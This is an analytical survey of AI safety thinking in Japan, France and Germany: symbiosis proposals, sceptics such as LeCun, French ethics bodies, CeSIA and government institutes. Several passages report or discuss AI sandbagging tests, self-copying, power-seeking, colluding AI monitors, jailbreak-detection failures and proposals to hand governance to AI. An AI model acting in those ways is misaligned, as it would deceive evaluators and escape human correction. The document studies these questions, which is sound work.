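Yamakawa's July lecture described four requirements for symbiosis. AI systems would have to develop ethical rules that favour people. An "AI immune system" would let some AIs detect and restrain others that misbehave. People and AIs would make a treaty for their joint defence. Groups of people whom the AIs trust would help manage a transition from human-led to shared and then to AI-led government.

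The last item is much more radical than the manifesto, which does not mention it. In *Life revolution scenario*, Yamakawa and Matsuo go further, proposing to hand leadership to a society of digital life so that life can last forever. Someone could easily sign a sentence about flourishing together without wanting AI to govern.

Hitoshi Matsubara, an AI researcher and early signatory, defends a much milder version. Some of his colleagues object that people don't live in symbiosis with tools, and that AI is only a tool. He replies that it can be both, and gives shogi (Japanese chess) as an example. When programs began to rival the best players, members of the public threatened some researchers. The programs are now far stronger than any person, yet the champion Sota Fujii trains with them and shogi is more popular than before.

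The example shows that people can keep enjoying an activity in which machines beat them. But a shogi program has no goals beyond the game, and Fujii can switch it off, so the example is weak evidence about the systems that worry Yamakawa.

### Whether coexistence presupposes alignment

When the manifesto appeared on LessWrong, a commenter objected that people would have to solve the alignment or control problem before they could live as equals with a superintelligence, because otherwise the system "can and eventually will do something we consider catastrophic". On this view, the manifesto describes symbiosis as a successful outcome but doesn't explain how to reach it.

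Another forum user replied that the manifesto implies more spending on alignment, not less, and does not promise equality. The user saw its value in cases where people have lost control of a partly aligned superintelligence, because preparation could then make the difference between a tolerable outcome and a terrible one. This defence of the research is reasonable, but it softens the original text, which calls for "equal coexistence with AI".

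Yamakawa's own answer, *Emergent Machine Ethics* (Yamakawa, Rzepka and colleagues, 2025), came at the end of the year. It argues that attempts to control AI will fail because human supervisors cannot keep up with systems they no longer understand, values fixed in advance will go out of date as people change their minds, and groups of interacting AI systems may behave in ways nobody designed.

The first reason is serious, and alignment researchers everywhere are working on it. The second is weaker, because people can change a system's values only while they still control it. The third is as much a problem for symbiosis as for control, because an immune system made of AIs depends on the watchers not colluding with the AIs they watch.

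Yamakawa, Rzepka and colleagues want to find the conditions under which ethical behaviour becomes stable in a society of people and AIs. They borrow from game theory the idea of a strategy that persists when a few participants try something else. Developers would use familiar alignment methods, such as learning from human examples and training a model on written principles, but only to influence the system's starting point. They would then gradually allow it more autonomy and explain the reasons for human values to it. The researchers suspect that the way people treat AI today may affect how a superintelligence regards them later.

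They admit that none of this guarantees success, and call the development of friendly ethics in a superintelligence "not inevitable; it is a hope". In doing so, they concede most of the objection. Symbiosis does need alignment at the start, and its supporters expect to use the same tools. In *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"*, Yamakawa (2025) also hypothesizes that advanced AI may converge on benevolent values under certain conditions, but researchers would have to discover those conditions and bring them about.

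The remaining dispute is whether people should plan to keep the power to correct mistakes. If control is achievable, planning to give it up would be reckless, because a small error in the system's initial values could become permanent. But if control is bound to fail, a plan that depends on it is worthless, while Yamakawa's at least addresses the situation people would be in. He has given reasons to expect control to become very difficult but has not shown that it is impossible.

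His colleagues' practical proposals also involve more control than their language suggests. At a second meeting, recorded in Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, speakers wanted the immune system to detect an AI using abnormal amounts of computing power and shut it down within ten seconds, which Western control researchers would probably welcome.

### ALIGN and AI Safety Tokyo

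The symbiosis researchers and Japan's more conventional alignment researchers belong to the same organisation, the AI Alignment Network, or ALIGN. Koichi Takahashi of RIKEN and Keio University chairs it, Kanai co-founded it, and Yamakawa is a director. Since 1 January 2026, the symbiosis work has had its own branch there, the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter (2026), which Yamakawa chairs.

ALIGN's founding date is uncertain. Takahashi's slides, *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (2024), give it as September 2024, but he presented them that June, when ALIGN already had about 100 active volunteers. September may have been the planned date of its formal launch, or "2024" may be an error for "2023". A year later, Hayashi (2025) counted more than 290 community members. ALIGN's external advisers include Dan Hendrycks, the American researcher whose categories Concordia AI adapted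 for China.

Takahashi told his audience that Japan had paid little attention to the long-term risks of AI and had only a minor presence in alignment research. He wanted to make the subject a normal part of Japanese research and policy within 18 months. ALIGN ran study groups on interpretability and governance, held a contest with the JSAI for scenarios of a superintelligent future, and planned what Takahashi called the first introductory alignment course in Japanese.

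He also proposed a wider meaning for "alignment". In his scheme, narrow alignment makes a single AI system, present or future, follow human intentions and values. Broad alignment aims at a harmonious society of people and many AI systems. In Jha and colleagues' terms, the goal therefore includes social judiciousness as well as takeover avoidance. Yamakawa's symbiosis fits within broad alignment but doesn't replace the rest of the scheme.

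The other main group, AI Safety Tokyo, began in January 2023 and holds its seminars in English, while ALIGN's are in Japanese. Its members have discussed Anthropic's interpretability research, the AI 2027 scenario and Japan's new AI law. A similar group in London might discuss much the same topics.

They also invited Yusuke Hayashi, a director of ALIGN, to present a theoretical result that he uses to argue for symbiosis. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learner. AIXI considers every environment a computer could simulate, gives more weight to those that match its experience, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. A more practical relative, Self-AIXI, learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible future.

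"Empowerment" measures how far an agent's choices determine what happens next. An agent that can reliably bring about any one of four outcomes has two bits of empowerment, and one whose actions all lead to the same result has none. Hayashi and Takahashi show that an approximate version of this quantity, for Self-AIXI, splits into two parts:

*variational empowerment = mutual information between actions and outcomes − gap between the agent's policy and the best policy*

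As the agent learns, the gap shrinks towards zero, so the total rises. Hayashi and Takahashi therefore conclude that an agent improving itself also maximises its empowerment. Earlier theorists had explained power-seeking as a means to reward. Hayashi and Takahashi add that an agent might also seek power out of something like curiosity. It might prefer a situation with many options to one with few, even when both bring the same immediate reward.

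The mathematics supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the title. Closing the gap makes the agent's policy match the best one, but it does not increase the other part, which measures the agent's influence over outcomes. Showing that the best policy leads to more influence requires a further argument. Hayashi and Takahashi argue that maximising reward often requires states in which the agent keeps or expands its control, but that is close to the older explanation. They ran no experiments.

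Hayashi went further than the paper in his talk at the second symbiosis meeting. According to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, he said that the most intelligent possible AI would depart from human instructions to pursue its own objectives, and that this made symbiosis and an immune system indispensable. Even if he is right about how such an AI would behave, that conclusion does not follow. An agent that always wants more options would be a difficult partner, and might see a treaty with people as another restriction to escape.

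### A shortage of money

Esa Koskinen, the volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, spent about 120 hours in 2026 studying the finances of Japanese safety groups. He estimates that they need another $2.1 million, which would let them hire about 35 researchers and ten other staff in 2027. That is about 0.5% of Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving alone. He runs one of the groups that would benefit, so the estimate is partly a fundraising appeal, but he has published the spreadsheet behind it.

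People Koskinen knows submitted 20 to 25 grant applications in 2026, and the only ones that succeeded were very small grants for hiring venues. He also knows about a dozen people who came to Japan, did independent safety research for around six months and then left the field because they found no funding. An annual safety conference that began in Tokyo moved to Oxford in 2026, which he blames partly on the lack of a funded community in Japan.

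By Koskinen's figures, a Japanese researcher costs roughly half as much to employ as an American one, so a foreign donor could achieve a lot with a small grant. Still, the shortage suggests that demand within Japan is weak. Chinese alignment groups are mostly parts of universities or state-backed laboratories, whereas most of the groups on Koskinen's list depend on volunteers. ALIGN's leaders hold posts at respected institutions, and Tohoku University has a division for alignment and safety research, but few Japanese institutions seem to pay people specifically to work on alignment.

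### Shinto, Astro Boy and the surveys

Japanese researchers and foreigners alike usually explain Japan's interest in coexistence by its culture. In his 2017 interview, Yamakawa mentioned the belief that *kami*, or spirits, live in all things, which blurs the line between living beings and machines. He and Matsuo cited the robot heroes Astro Boy and Doraemon. At the first symbiosis meeting, speakers compared a society of many AIs to the "eight million gods" of Shinto, and Matsubara suggested that Christians find equality with machines harder to accept because they see people as rulers of the world.

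The explanation is probably true for some individuals. Matsubara said he agreed to sign the manifesto almost by reflex, and traced this to reading *Astro Boy* as a child. He has described building Astro Boy as his personal goal.

It describes the Japanese public much less accurately. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues surveyed 467 people from seven countries for *The Influence of People's Culture and Prior Experiences with Aibo on Their Attitude towards Robots* (2007). The Japanese participants were less positive about robots than the stereotype suggests, and the American participants were the most positive. About half the participants came from online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the sample did not represent any country's population.

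Karl MacDorman and colleagues compared staff at a Japanese and an American university in *Does Japan Really Have Robot Mania?* (2009). The Japanese staff had far more experience with robots. But in tests of rapid association, both groups associated pleasant things more strongly with people than with robots, and weapons more strongly with robots than with people. The researchers concluded that something other than attitudes, such as economic structure or government policy, better explains why Japan uses so many robots.

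Both studies are old and concern robots, not chatbots or superintelligence, so they cannot show what Japanese people think of AI now. But they remove the main support for the cultural theory, which assumes that Japanese people like robots more than other people do.

The theory has other problems. Koskinen describes Japanese culture as both cautious and optimistic about technology, a combination that could explain almost any attitude to AI. The stories also show people treating robots badly, not just living in harmony with them. A commenter on Conjecture's report pointed out that many of the *Astro Boy* stories are about robots' civil rights. Coexistence also has supporters outside Japan. Yamakawa, Rzepka and colleagues draw on "organic alignment", an idea from the American company Softmax, in which AIs learn to cooperate somewhat like cells in a body.

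The Japanese word 共生 (*kyōsei*) may also mislead foreigners. It means symbiosis in biology, but officials use it in the ordinary phrase for an inclusive society. Tohoku University's *AI共生社会研究部門 [Society and AI Research Division]* has the word in its Japanese name but not its English one. The division's stated aims are methods and rules for using AI, which have little to do with spirits or with giving machines power.

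Culture may well have affected which metaphors Yamakawa chose and how comfortable his listeners were with them. He says that being Japanese has surely influenced his proposal and could bias it. But his reasons for the proposal, such as the difficulty of control and the danger of nuclear war, come mostly from international literature, and a reader can judge them without knowing anything about Shinto.

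### What the government has built

The Japanese government has shown little interest in symbiosis. It set up the Japan AI Safety Institute in February 2024, following the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 discussions on AI that Japan led in 2023. The institute defines AI safety as a "human-centric" condition in which people maintain safety and fairness, protect privacy and security, and keep systems transparent. It lists physical, psychological and economic harms. It does not mention loss of control in the definition, though that could count as a physical risk. Most of the rest would count as AI ethics in the English-language debate.

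The institute's publications follow the definition. They include guides to testing AI systems and to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and a handbook on data quality. According to Koskinen, the institute has not published an evaluation of a frontier model. It has taken part in joint testing exercises with its foreign counterparts, according to Japan AI Safety Institute's *活動(International)*. It also signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic in October 2025 and OpenAI in May 2026, which could give it the access it would need to test frontier models itself.

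Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, mainly to encourage the development and use of AI. The law created a headquarters under the prime minister to draw up a national plan. It also allows the government to investigate harmful cases and advise the companies involved, but it has no penalties. A Japanese company that released an unsafe model might still be liable under older laws. The AI Safety Tokyo seminar on the law described it as treating AI as critical infrastructure for growth, security and innovation.

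The government has since raised the institute's supplementary budget from ¥380 million (about $2.4 million) for the 2024 financial year to ¥8.8 billion (about $56 million) for 2025. In December 2025, the first national plan under the law required the institute to double its staff immediately, and the prime minister has told it to aim for about 200 people, roughly the size of its British counterpart. In April 2026 it had 31 staff. Many were on loan from companies and ministries, and some also held other jobs.

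Koskinen doubts that much of this money will reach independent researchers. The institute gives no grants, and the state's other programmes for AI safety research suit large companies and consortia better than small non-profits. He finds the institute's staff overworked and unable to look beyond their immediate tasks. The institute is well funded but short of people, even though trained volunteers nearby cannot find salaried work.

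## France: sceptical laboratories, an ethics tradition and a new safety movement

French already had a good word for alignment, and France has trained many of the people who build advanced AI. Yet for years its best-known researchers dismissed the fear of losing control of AI, while officials worried more about privacy, discrimination and dependence on American companies. A safety movement that began among students in the early 2020s is now heard in parliament, where its members argue with people from both groups.

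### The singularity as a myth

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a Paris computer scientist, was chair of the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research organisation, when he published *Le Mythe de la singularité* ("The Myth of the Singularity") in 2017. The singularity is the supposed moment when machines overtake people and go on improving themselves faster than anyone could follow. Ganascia thinks the idea has more in common with religion than with computer science.

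Ganascia starts with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Believers in the singularity extend that trend until computers surpass the human brain. He objects that a past trend is not guaranteed to continue, and that faster computers are not necessarily more intelligent.

Ganascia also objects to how people use the word "autonomy". Engineers call a car autonomous if it drives without anyone at the wheel, while philosophers, following Kant, call a person autonomous if they decide which rules to live by. A learning program may surprise its makers, but they chose what to reward it for. Ganascia therefore considers it autonomous only in the engineers' sense, with no purposes of its own that could conflict with its makers'.

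He compares companies that warn about their own machines to firefighters who start fires. The warnings advertise how powerful the product is and distract people from the power these companies already hold.

This is a good reply to anyone who predicts the date of the singularity by extending a curve, but a much weaker one to Wiener or Bostrom. Wiener's bottle factory also has no purposes of its own, yet it ruins its owner. A company's interest in a warning doesn't make the warning false, and Yudkowsky was writing about the danger long before companies sold chatbots.

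### LeCun and the layer of granite

Yann LeCun's scepticism has more influence among engineers. He is French, shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and led AI research at Meta for years before leaving to found the company AMI Labs. In 2023 he called the fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous".

He argues that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, will not lead to human-level intelligence. Such a model writes an answer one word (strictly, one fragment of a word) at a time. Suppose each new word has a small chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and that the model can never get back. The chance that an answer of *n* words is still correct at the end is

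*P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ*

If *e* is 1 per cent and the answer has 500 words, the chance is below 1 per cent.

The arithmetic is right, but the assumption that a model can't recover from an error is doubtful. If errors accumulated in this way, models should do worse when they write pages of working before answering. Patrick Pérez, director of the Paris laboratory Kyutai, described the opposite at a parliamentary hearing on 2 April 2026. *Où va l'IA* (2026), the transcript from the French parliament's joint science and technology office (Opecst), records him saying that models had risen from primary-school to university level in some fields within a year. He credited techniques that let them take their time and split hard questions into easier ones.

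LeCun's other technical argument is that a language model learns how objects fall and break mostly from text, whereas a small child learns this by watching and touching them. He wants to build "world models" instead. Jean Ponce, a computer scientist who has worked with him, explained to Opecst that such a system learns from sensory data to predict the effects of an action, such as a robot's step to the left. It predicts a learned, simplified representation of the next image, which leaves out details that don't matter. Ponce was cautious about the results, which so far include some fairly simple robot tasks.

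The deputy Alexandre Sabatou recalled that when Opecst was preparing an earlier report in 2024, LeCun had predicted much smaller advances in the coming years, saying that researchers who kept digging would eventually hit a layer of granite. Yoshua Bengio had told the same inquiry that artificial general intelligence might come very soon.

The predicted barrier to AI progress has not appeared so far. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau, who directs science at Inria, the national computing research institute, told the hearing that AI had gone from the level of a mathematics student to that of a researcher in one year. Some of his colleagues now finish in hours proofs that would once have taken them weeks.

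LeCun also argues that the machines he wants to build would be safe, so his view of the danger could be right even if his forecast about language models is wrong. These machines would predict the results of possible actions and choose the one with the lowest "cost". Engineers would build in certain costs permanently as guardrails. A kitchen robot, for instance, could not swing its arms near people while holding a knife. LeCun expects engineers to improve these guardrails gradually, as they improved jet engines, starting with machines no cleverer than a rat or a cat.

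This is an alignment proposal, whatever LeCun calls it, and it has the usual difficulty of writing objectives that still express what people want when the machine finds a plan nobody thought of. A system that searches for the plan that best meets its objectives is also closer to Bostrom's paperclip maker than a chatbot is. Trial and error works well for improving engines because an engine behaves the same on the test bench as it does in use, but an AI system may behave differently when it is being tested.

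LeCun adds that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He attributes that desire to the evolution of social animals and points to orangutans, which are clever but mostly solitary and show little interest in ruling others. Bostrom's argument assumes only that the machine has a goal it can't achieve once switched off, not that it wants to dominate. LeCun responded to that argument in a 2019 exchange with Stuart Russell, saying that an engineer would have to be remarkably stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. LeCun and Russell therefore agree that such a machine would be dangerous, but disagree about how easily competent people could build one by mistake.

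### Keeping the upper hand

The French ethics tradition begins with a different worry, that people will let computers make decisions that humans should make and answer for. The data protection law of 1978 opens with the principle that computing must serve every citizen. It barred courts from basing a judgement of someone's behaviour on an automated profile and created the data protection authority, the CNIL.

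In 2017 the CNIL applied this principle to the software that allocated university places to school-leavers. It ordered the ministry to stop deciding on applicants by algorithm alone and to tell them more clearly how the system worked. The complaint was that an 18-year-old could lose a place without anyone considering their case.

That December the CNIL published a report on the ethics of algorithms and AI after a public debate in which some 3,000 people took part. Its title asks how people can "garder la main", a phrase that card players use for keeping the lead. The CNIL proposed two principles:

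- *Loyauté* (loyalty or fairness) means that an algorithm should not work against its users' interests, including their interests as citizens and members of a community.
- *Vigilance* means that everyone involved, from the designer to the user, should keep questioning systems that change as they learn and that people tend to trust too much.

*Loyauté* (loyalty) is close to what Jha and colleagues call social judiciousness. A recommender that gains engagement by angering its viewers violates its duty of loyalty to them. The CNIL also recommended a national platform for auditing algorithms, because such a duty has little effect unless outsiders can check whether a company has met it.

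Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, brought such concerns into industrial policy with a report for the government in March 2018. Its title, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle*, plays on "sens", which means both "meaning" and "direction". Villani wanted France to concentrate on health, transport, the environment and defence, open up public data, and train experts to audit algorithms for discrimination. He also called for a national ethics committee, and a pilot version began work in 2019. Superintelligence is a minor topic in both his report and the CNIL's.

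Raja Chatila, an emeritus professor of robotics at the Sorbonne who has spent years on international committees on AI ethics, is a current example of this tradition. Opening the 2026 hearing as a scientific adviser to Opecst, he worried about devices that read brain data, chatbots that act as psychologists for vulnerable people, and children who learn from a machine. He said statistical systems can mix truth and falsehood so thoroughly that nobody can separate them. The usual remedy, he said, is human control, but he asked, "will it always be possible?"

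That question is hard for his own tradition to answer, because rules on human oversight assume that a supervisor can understand what a system is doing and has time to object. Gerbeau told the same hearing that some senior programmers hardly write code any more and no longer have time to reread what the AI writes for them. A person in that position is still legally responsible but has little control.

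Laurent Simon, who holds a chair in trustworthy AI in Bordeaux, offered a partial solution. "I only trust what has been proved," he told the hearing. In his proposed procedure, a language model translates a user's question into a formal language, the user confirms the translation, a proven mathematical method works out the answer, and the model turns that answer back into ordinary French. The model can be inventive because the mathematical method will reject its mistakes. France is strong in this field. Inria researchers built CompCert, a compiler that comes with a proof that it translates source code correctly.

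The method suits Simon's example of dangerous drug combinations because researchers have established which drugs interact. He conceded that it doesn't work for political decisions or ordinary conversation. Daniel Andler, a philosopher who also advises Opecst, thought Simon was repeating earlier attempts to base AI on formal logic, which had already failed. Even a successful proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so Wiener's problem of asking for the wrong thing remains.

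### YouTube as the first alignment problem

Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician with a popular French science channel on YouTube, and El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a computer scientist, brought the word "alignment" into this discussion. In their book *Le Fabuleux Chantier* (2019), they argue that the first powerful AI systems to need aligning are the algorithms that recommend videos and posts.

Hoang and El Mhamdi's argument rests mainly on scale. Around that time, YouTube reported that people watched a billion hours of video a day and that its recommendations led to about 70 per cent of viewing. An algorithm with that much influence can affect elections, vaccination and public anger even if it isn't clever. Hoang and El Mhamdi do not dismiss more advanced AI. They think that people who can't align an existing system with a fairly simple task are unlikely to align a superintelligence, and that work on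 the existing system would also produce methods researchers need later.

The two had studied how a network of computers can reach a correct result when some of them are faulty or hostile, and they see the same problem in algorithms that learn from people. A company that trains an algorithm on clicks and comments also trains it on activity from fake accounts, so an algorithm that gets better at learning from all users also gets better at learning from propagandists.

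With other volunteers they built Tournesol ("sunflower"), a non-profit platform on which people compare two videos at a time and say which one YouTube should recommend more widely. They can also compare the videos on reliability, clarity and other criteria. The platform turns the votes into recommendations in stages:

1. It gives each contributor's videos scores that fit that person's comparisons as well as possible.
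2. It puts different people's scores on a common scale, because some contributors use extreme ratings and others don't.
3. It combines the scores with a method that behaves like a median, so that no single person can move the result very far.

Suppose nine people give a video 10 points and an attacker gives it −1,000. The average falls to −91, but the median stays at 10. An attacker could still change the median by using many accounts, so Tournesol also gives more weight to contributors who seem likely to be real people.

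When models are trained on human feedback, a company usually decides whose judgements count and how much. Anyone can check how Tournesol does this, because its code and public votes are available. But its volunteers are not a cross-section of society, and a median can't correct a bias that most of them share. YouTube can also ignore the scores. It earns money from the time people spend watching, so a better algorithm would not be enough without a law or a change of business model.

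A recommender system also does not try to avoid being switched off. There is a strong case for starting with recommender systems if the concern is public debate, but doing so helps less with a system that deceives its testers.

### From a student group to CeSIA

Students from the École normale supérieure (ENS) and similar schools founded EffiSciences in the early 2020s to interest young scientists in neglected problems, including catastrophic risks from AI. They took their arguments mostly from the English-language debate. Siméon Campos, one of the founders, later started SaferAI, a Paris organisation that rates companies' risk management. Others from the group created the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA).

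CeSIA runs accredited courses on the safety of general-purpose AI at the ENS in Paris and in a master's programme at Paris-Saclay that attracts many of the country's best students. It described these as the only such courses in France. Its ten-day "ML4Good" camps teach technical safety work, and others had copied the format about a dozen times by the end of 2024, including in Brazil. Erasmus+, the European Union's education programme, paid for some of the camps.

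Its main research project at the time tested safeguards, which are separate programs that monitor a chatbot's conversations for attempts to make it misbehave. Every safeguard detected fewer than 34.2 per cent of the attempts in at least one collection. A company that relies on one of these programs may therefore have almost no protection against some tricks, even if the program catches familiar ones.

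To suit its audience, CeSIA generally explains the risks using failures that researchers have already demonstrated, and avoids theoretical arguments such as Bostrom's. That is sensible in France, where Ganascia and LeCun had taught people to regard such arguments as science fiction. CeSIA also advised or gave interviews to nine French YouTubers, and one of their videos drew over three million views in a month. CeSIA compares this to almost a tenth of French YouTube users, but some people may have watched more than once, and some viewers were probably in Belgium, Switzerland or Quebec.

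Most of the general funding that CeSIA listed came from foreign donors, including the German charity Effektiv Spenden, the American Survival and Flourishing Fund and a new Swedish foundation. By that measure, the movement depends partly on support from abroad. The universities that give credit for CeSIA's courses are better evidence of demand within France, as is the European Commission's decision to have the centre assess the risk of AI manipulation.

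In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, CeSIA launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines with The Future Society and Russell's centre at Berkeley. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on enforceable limits that no AI system or user may cross. Arthur Grimonpont, who leads CeSIA's advocacy, told Opecst that 12 Nobel laureates had signed.

The call covers uses of AI, such as impersonating people on a large scale, and capabilities, such as an AI system copying itself without permission. This helps to explain the range of signatories, since a French ethicist can support limits on uses while a Californian safety researcher supports limits on capabilities. The text leaves governments to choose the actual lines, which made it easier to sign. Negotiating those lines will be hard, because a ban on a capability requires a test that can detect it.

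### The 2024 commission and its critics

The government had meanwhile asked a commission how France should respond to generative AI. The economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive, chaired it. Its members included LeCun, who then worked for Meta, and Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral.

The introduction to the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024) opens by reassuring readers that AI "is nothing new" and dates back to the 1950s, then describes it as a range of tools that are already everywhere. The commission warned against too much pessimism or optimism, and expected neither mass unemployment nor an automatic boost to growth. It wanted France to spend far more on computing power, training and research. Aghion and Bouverot presented these conclusions to parliament within weeks, at a hearing recorded in Opecst's *Audition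 de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024).

Safety campaigners published a counter-report in which they accused the commission of playing down the risks. They had reason to complain about its membership, because LeCun and Mensch both worked for companies that released open models, and strict rules on the most capable models would have cost those companies money. The commission had no equally prominent member who believed in catastrophic risk.

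The opening is also a poor guide to danger, because what matters for safety is what the newest systems can do. Neural networks date from the middle of the twentieth century, but models that write working attack code are recent. Still, the commission's task was broader than judging extreme risks. The government wanted advice on growth and independence from American suppliers, and the state was already putting €1.1 billion into a phase of its AI strategy meant mainly to spread the technology through the economy. With that brief, the commission would probably have said little about loss of control even without LeCun.

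### The hearing of April 2026

Two years later, Opecst invited Grimonpont, a safety campaigner, to give evidence alongside researchers, officials and business groups. Like Hoang and El Mhamdi, he began with recommendation algorithms. He called them humanity's first large-scale encounter with AI and said they determine what five billion people see for two and a half hours a day. He argued that their competition for attention had created an inverted meritocracy in which lies and outrage rise to the top.

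He then discussed the four dangers that European law treats as systemic for the most capable models: manipulation, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. On biology, he cited experts who thought AI had already made a man-made pandemic five times as likely. That figure is a specialist judgement, not a measurement, and the resulting probability is uncertain because the original one was small and uncertain.

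His evidence on loss of control was more concrete. Like TC260 a few months later, he described models that deliberately do badly in tests, which he said they do because a high score might prevent their release. He also described models that can copy or improve themselves. He added that researchers had seen such behaviour at least under experimental conditions, which leaves open how often it happens elsewhere.

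Grimonpont made three recommendations. First, Europe should enforce its existing laws. It had fined only one platform under the Digital Services Act, and he put the fine at 0.02 per cent of the owner's fortune. Second, AI systems should receive public money only if they are safe and useful to society. Third, governments should negotiate a binding treaty, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to ban AI uses and capabilities that endanger people across borders.

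Corinne Narassiguin, the senator who chaired the session, responded that existential risks were still very present but that people had "set them aside a little" to concentrate on nearer ones. She then asked the panel about technological sovereignty. Over the rest of the morning the speakers talked about French suppliers, staff who use unauthorised chatbots at work, and whether AI could help the environment, but nobody discussed the treaty.

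The positions nevertheless overlapped in places. Chatila had called the safety work that Grimonpont would present "very important", and Gerbeau listed loss of control among the problems of AI agents. Grimonpont in turn praised Gerbeau's search for alternatives to ever-larger models. Grimonpont and Inria's researchers could support the same research budget, but for different reasons. The researchers want smaller systems because they use less energy and reduce dependence on American companies, while Grimonpont wants Europe to stay out of the race because he thinks it is dangerous.

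Sabatou asked whether this enthusiasm for "frugal" AI was just an excuse for having less money than the Americans. The researchers all denied it, and Chatila pointed out that a brain reasons on a few tens of watts. The question was still fair, because French laboratories have an interest in believing that larger models are not the way forward, as does LeCun, whose company is developing an alternative. They may be right, but so far the largest models have kept improving.

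The speakers still disagreed near the end, when Stéphane Piednoir, the senator who heads Opecst, recalled a video called *L'horreur existentielle de l'usine à trombones* ("The existential horror of the paperclip factory"), which had made a strong impression on members in 2024. Grimonpont said that CeSIA had co-produced it. Chatila said it showed what "a stupid AI" could produce, and Piednoir agreed that it was a caricature.

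Chatila argues that a machine that turns the world into paperclips has failed to understand something, so a more intelligent one would be less likely to do it. In Bostrom's theory, the machine understands that people would object and does it anyway. CeSIA reaches more people by leaving this theory out of its presentations, but it may also give them the impression that better engineering will solve the problem.

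Piednoir thought that nobody could stop AI. He favoured guardrails, particularly against personal data theft and copyright breaches, and thought it an illusion to want more. Andler, who spoke last, was less certain than either side. He observed that everyone invited was interested in AI and generally in favour of it, and so likely to confirm one another's views. He said that nobody fully understands how language models work, so nobody knows all their risks or how to make them reliable. He also said that a maker of perfect artificial legs should not create a market by amputating real ones, and asked Opecst to start from what people need and to invite more dissenting voices.

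### What the public thinks

CeSIA argues that French citizens are closer to its position than to their government's. It commissioned a survey from the polling company OpinionWay and published the results in spring 2026 in *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*. Only 8 per cent of respondents wanted to speed up AI development in France and Europe, while 42 per cent wanted to slow it down sharply or pause it for a time. Three-quarters feared losing control of some AI systems, and 78 per cent worried that AI might help someone design chemical or biological weapons. Nearly eight in ten supported international agreements to ban uses and capabilities that threaten human life or fundamental rights.

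These numbers warrant some caution because the sponsor campaigns for the policies that the respondents approved, and its article omits the sample size and the wording of most questions. The headline figures also leave out half the respondents, who wanted neither to speed up nor to slow down sharply.

Respondents were also asked what should guide AI above all, and 62 per cent chose "safety, rights and ethics" while 21 per cent chose "performance and innovation". The first answer combines the concerns of the CNIL with those of CeSIA, so the result doesn't show whether people were thinking of, for example, faked nude pictures or a rogue superintelligence.

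The gap between the public and the government is so wide that it is probably real. President Macron had promised in February 2025 that "France will accelerate", and few respondents wanted that. But they gave up nothing by telling a pollster that AI should slow down, and the survey does not show how many would still agree if a slowdown meant fewer jobs in French companies or greater reliance on American ones.

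### INESIA

The French state's answer to the safety institutes abroad is INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, which the government announced in January 2025. It did not create a new legal entity. INESIA coordinates four existing bodies, which Gerbeau listed for Opecst:

| Body | Ordinary work |
|---|---|
| Inria | Research in computing |
| ANSSI | Defending the state and important companies against cyberattacks |
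| LNE | Measurement, and testing of products |
| PEReN | Technical expertise for the regulation of online platforms |

This was a quick and cheap way to start, because the four already employed people who knew how to test software and equipment. CeSIA had built close links with LNE, which it expected to set up the new body. The drawback is that each of the four has its own budget, superiors and priorities. An institute without its own staff may struggle to keep up when a company offers a few weeks' access to an unreleased model.

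Two administrations lead INESIA: the general secretariat for defence and national security, which works for the prime minister, and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. They represent security and industry. The CNIL, which in 2017 called for a national platform to audit algorithms, is not a member. The enterprise directorate also has two jobs that can conflict. Alexis Bacot, its representative at the hearing, said it supports French AI companies and encourages businesses to use their products, and also implements the European rules.

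In 2025, INESIA joined its foreign counterparts in an exercise on testing AI agents. It also contributes to an evaluation programme that Inria's funding agency had just launched when Gerbeau gave evidence. He called the evaluation of models and their security a wide-open subject and said that researchers were still very far from guaranteeing how a statistical model will behave.

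## Germany: technology assessment, human dignity and trustworthy AI

The Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, pays researchers to do technology assessment (*Technikfolgenabschätzung*), the organised study of a technology's effects on society for the people who have to fund, regulate or forbid it. In France, politicians do similar work as members of Opecst, the parliament's technology office. Many German experts came to AI from technology assessment or philosophy, and they asked how AI would affect people's freedom and responsibility before they asked what goals an AI system might have.

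### What assessors ask

The US Congress set up the first office for technology assessment in 1972 and closed it in 1995. The Bundestag has had its own, known as TAB, since 1990. The Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe runs it. Members of parliament choose the topics. TAB's staff then gather expert reports, compare the likely effects and set out options, but leave the decision to the politicians. In spring 2023 they gave parliament a paper on ChatGPT that covered, among other things, how such models work, where people might use them and how they could affect schools.

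Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to decide which patients doctors see first. An assessor would ask who is liable for a mistake, whether nurses would lose the skill of judging urgency, and whether the hospital would do more good by spending the money on staff. The assessor could also conclude that the hospital should not buy the system. Alignment researchers mostly assume that somebody will build it, and would ask what it learned to pursue in training and whether it would behave the same way in an emergency unlike any in its data.

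Technology assessors face a timing problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. A society can easily change a technology while it is new, but doesn't yet know its effects. By the time it knows them, too many people depend on the technology. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for advanced AI, in which governments that act early may choose ineffective measures, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. Assessors usually recommend watching closely and correcting course. That is sensible for most technologies, but it assumes that people can still correct course, which they could not do after losing control of an AI system.

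### Reason and authorship

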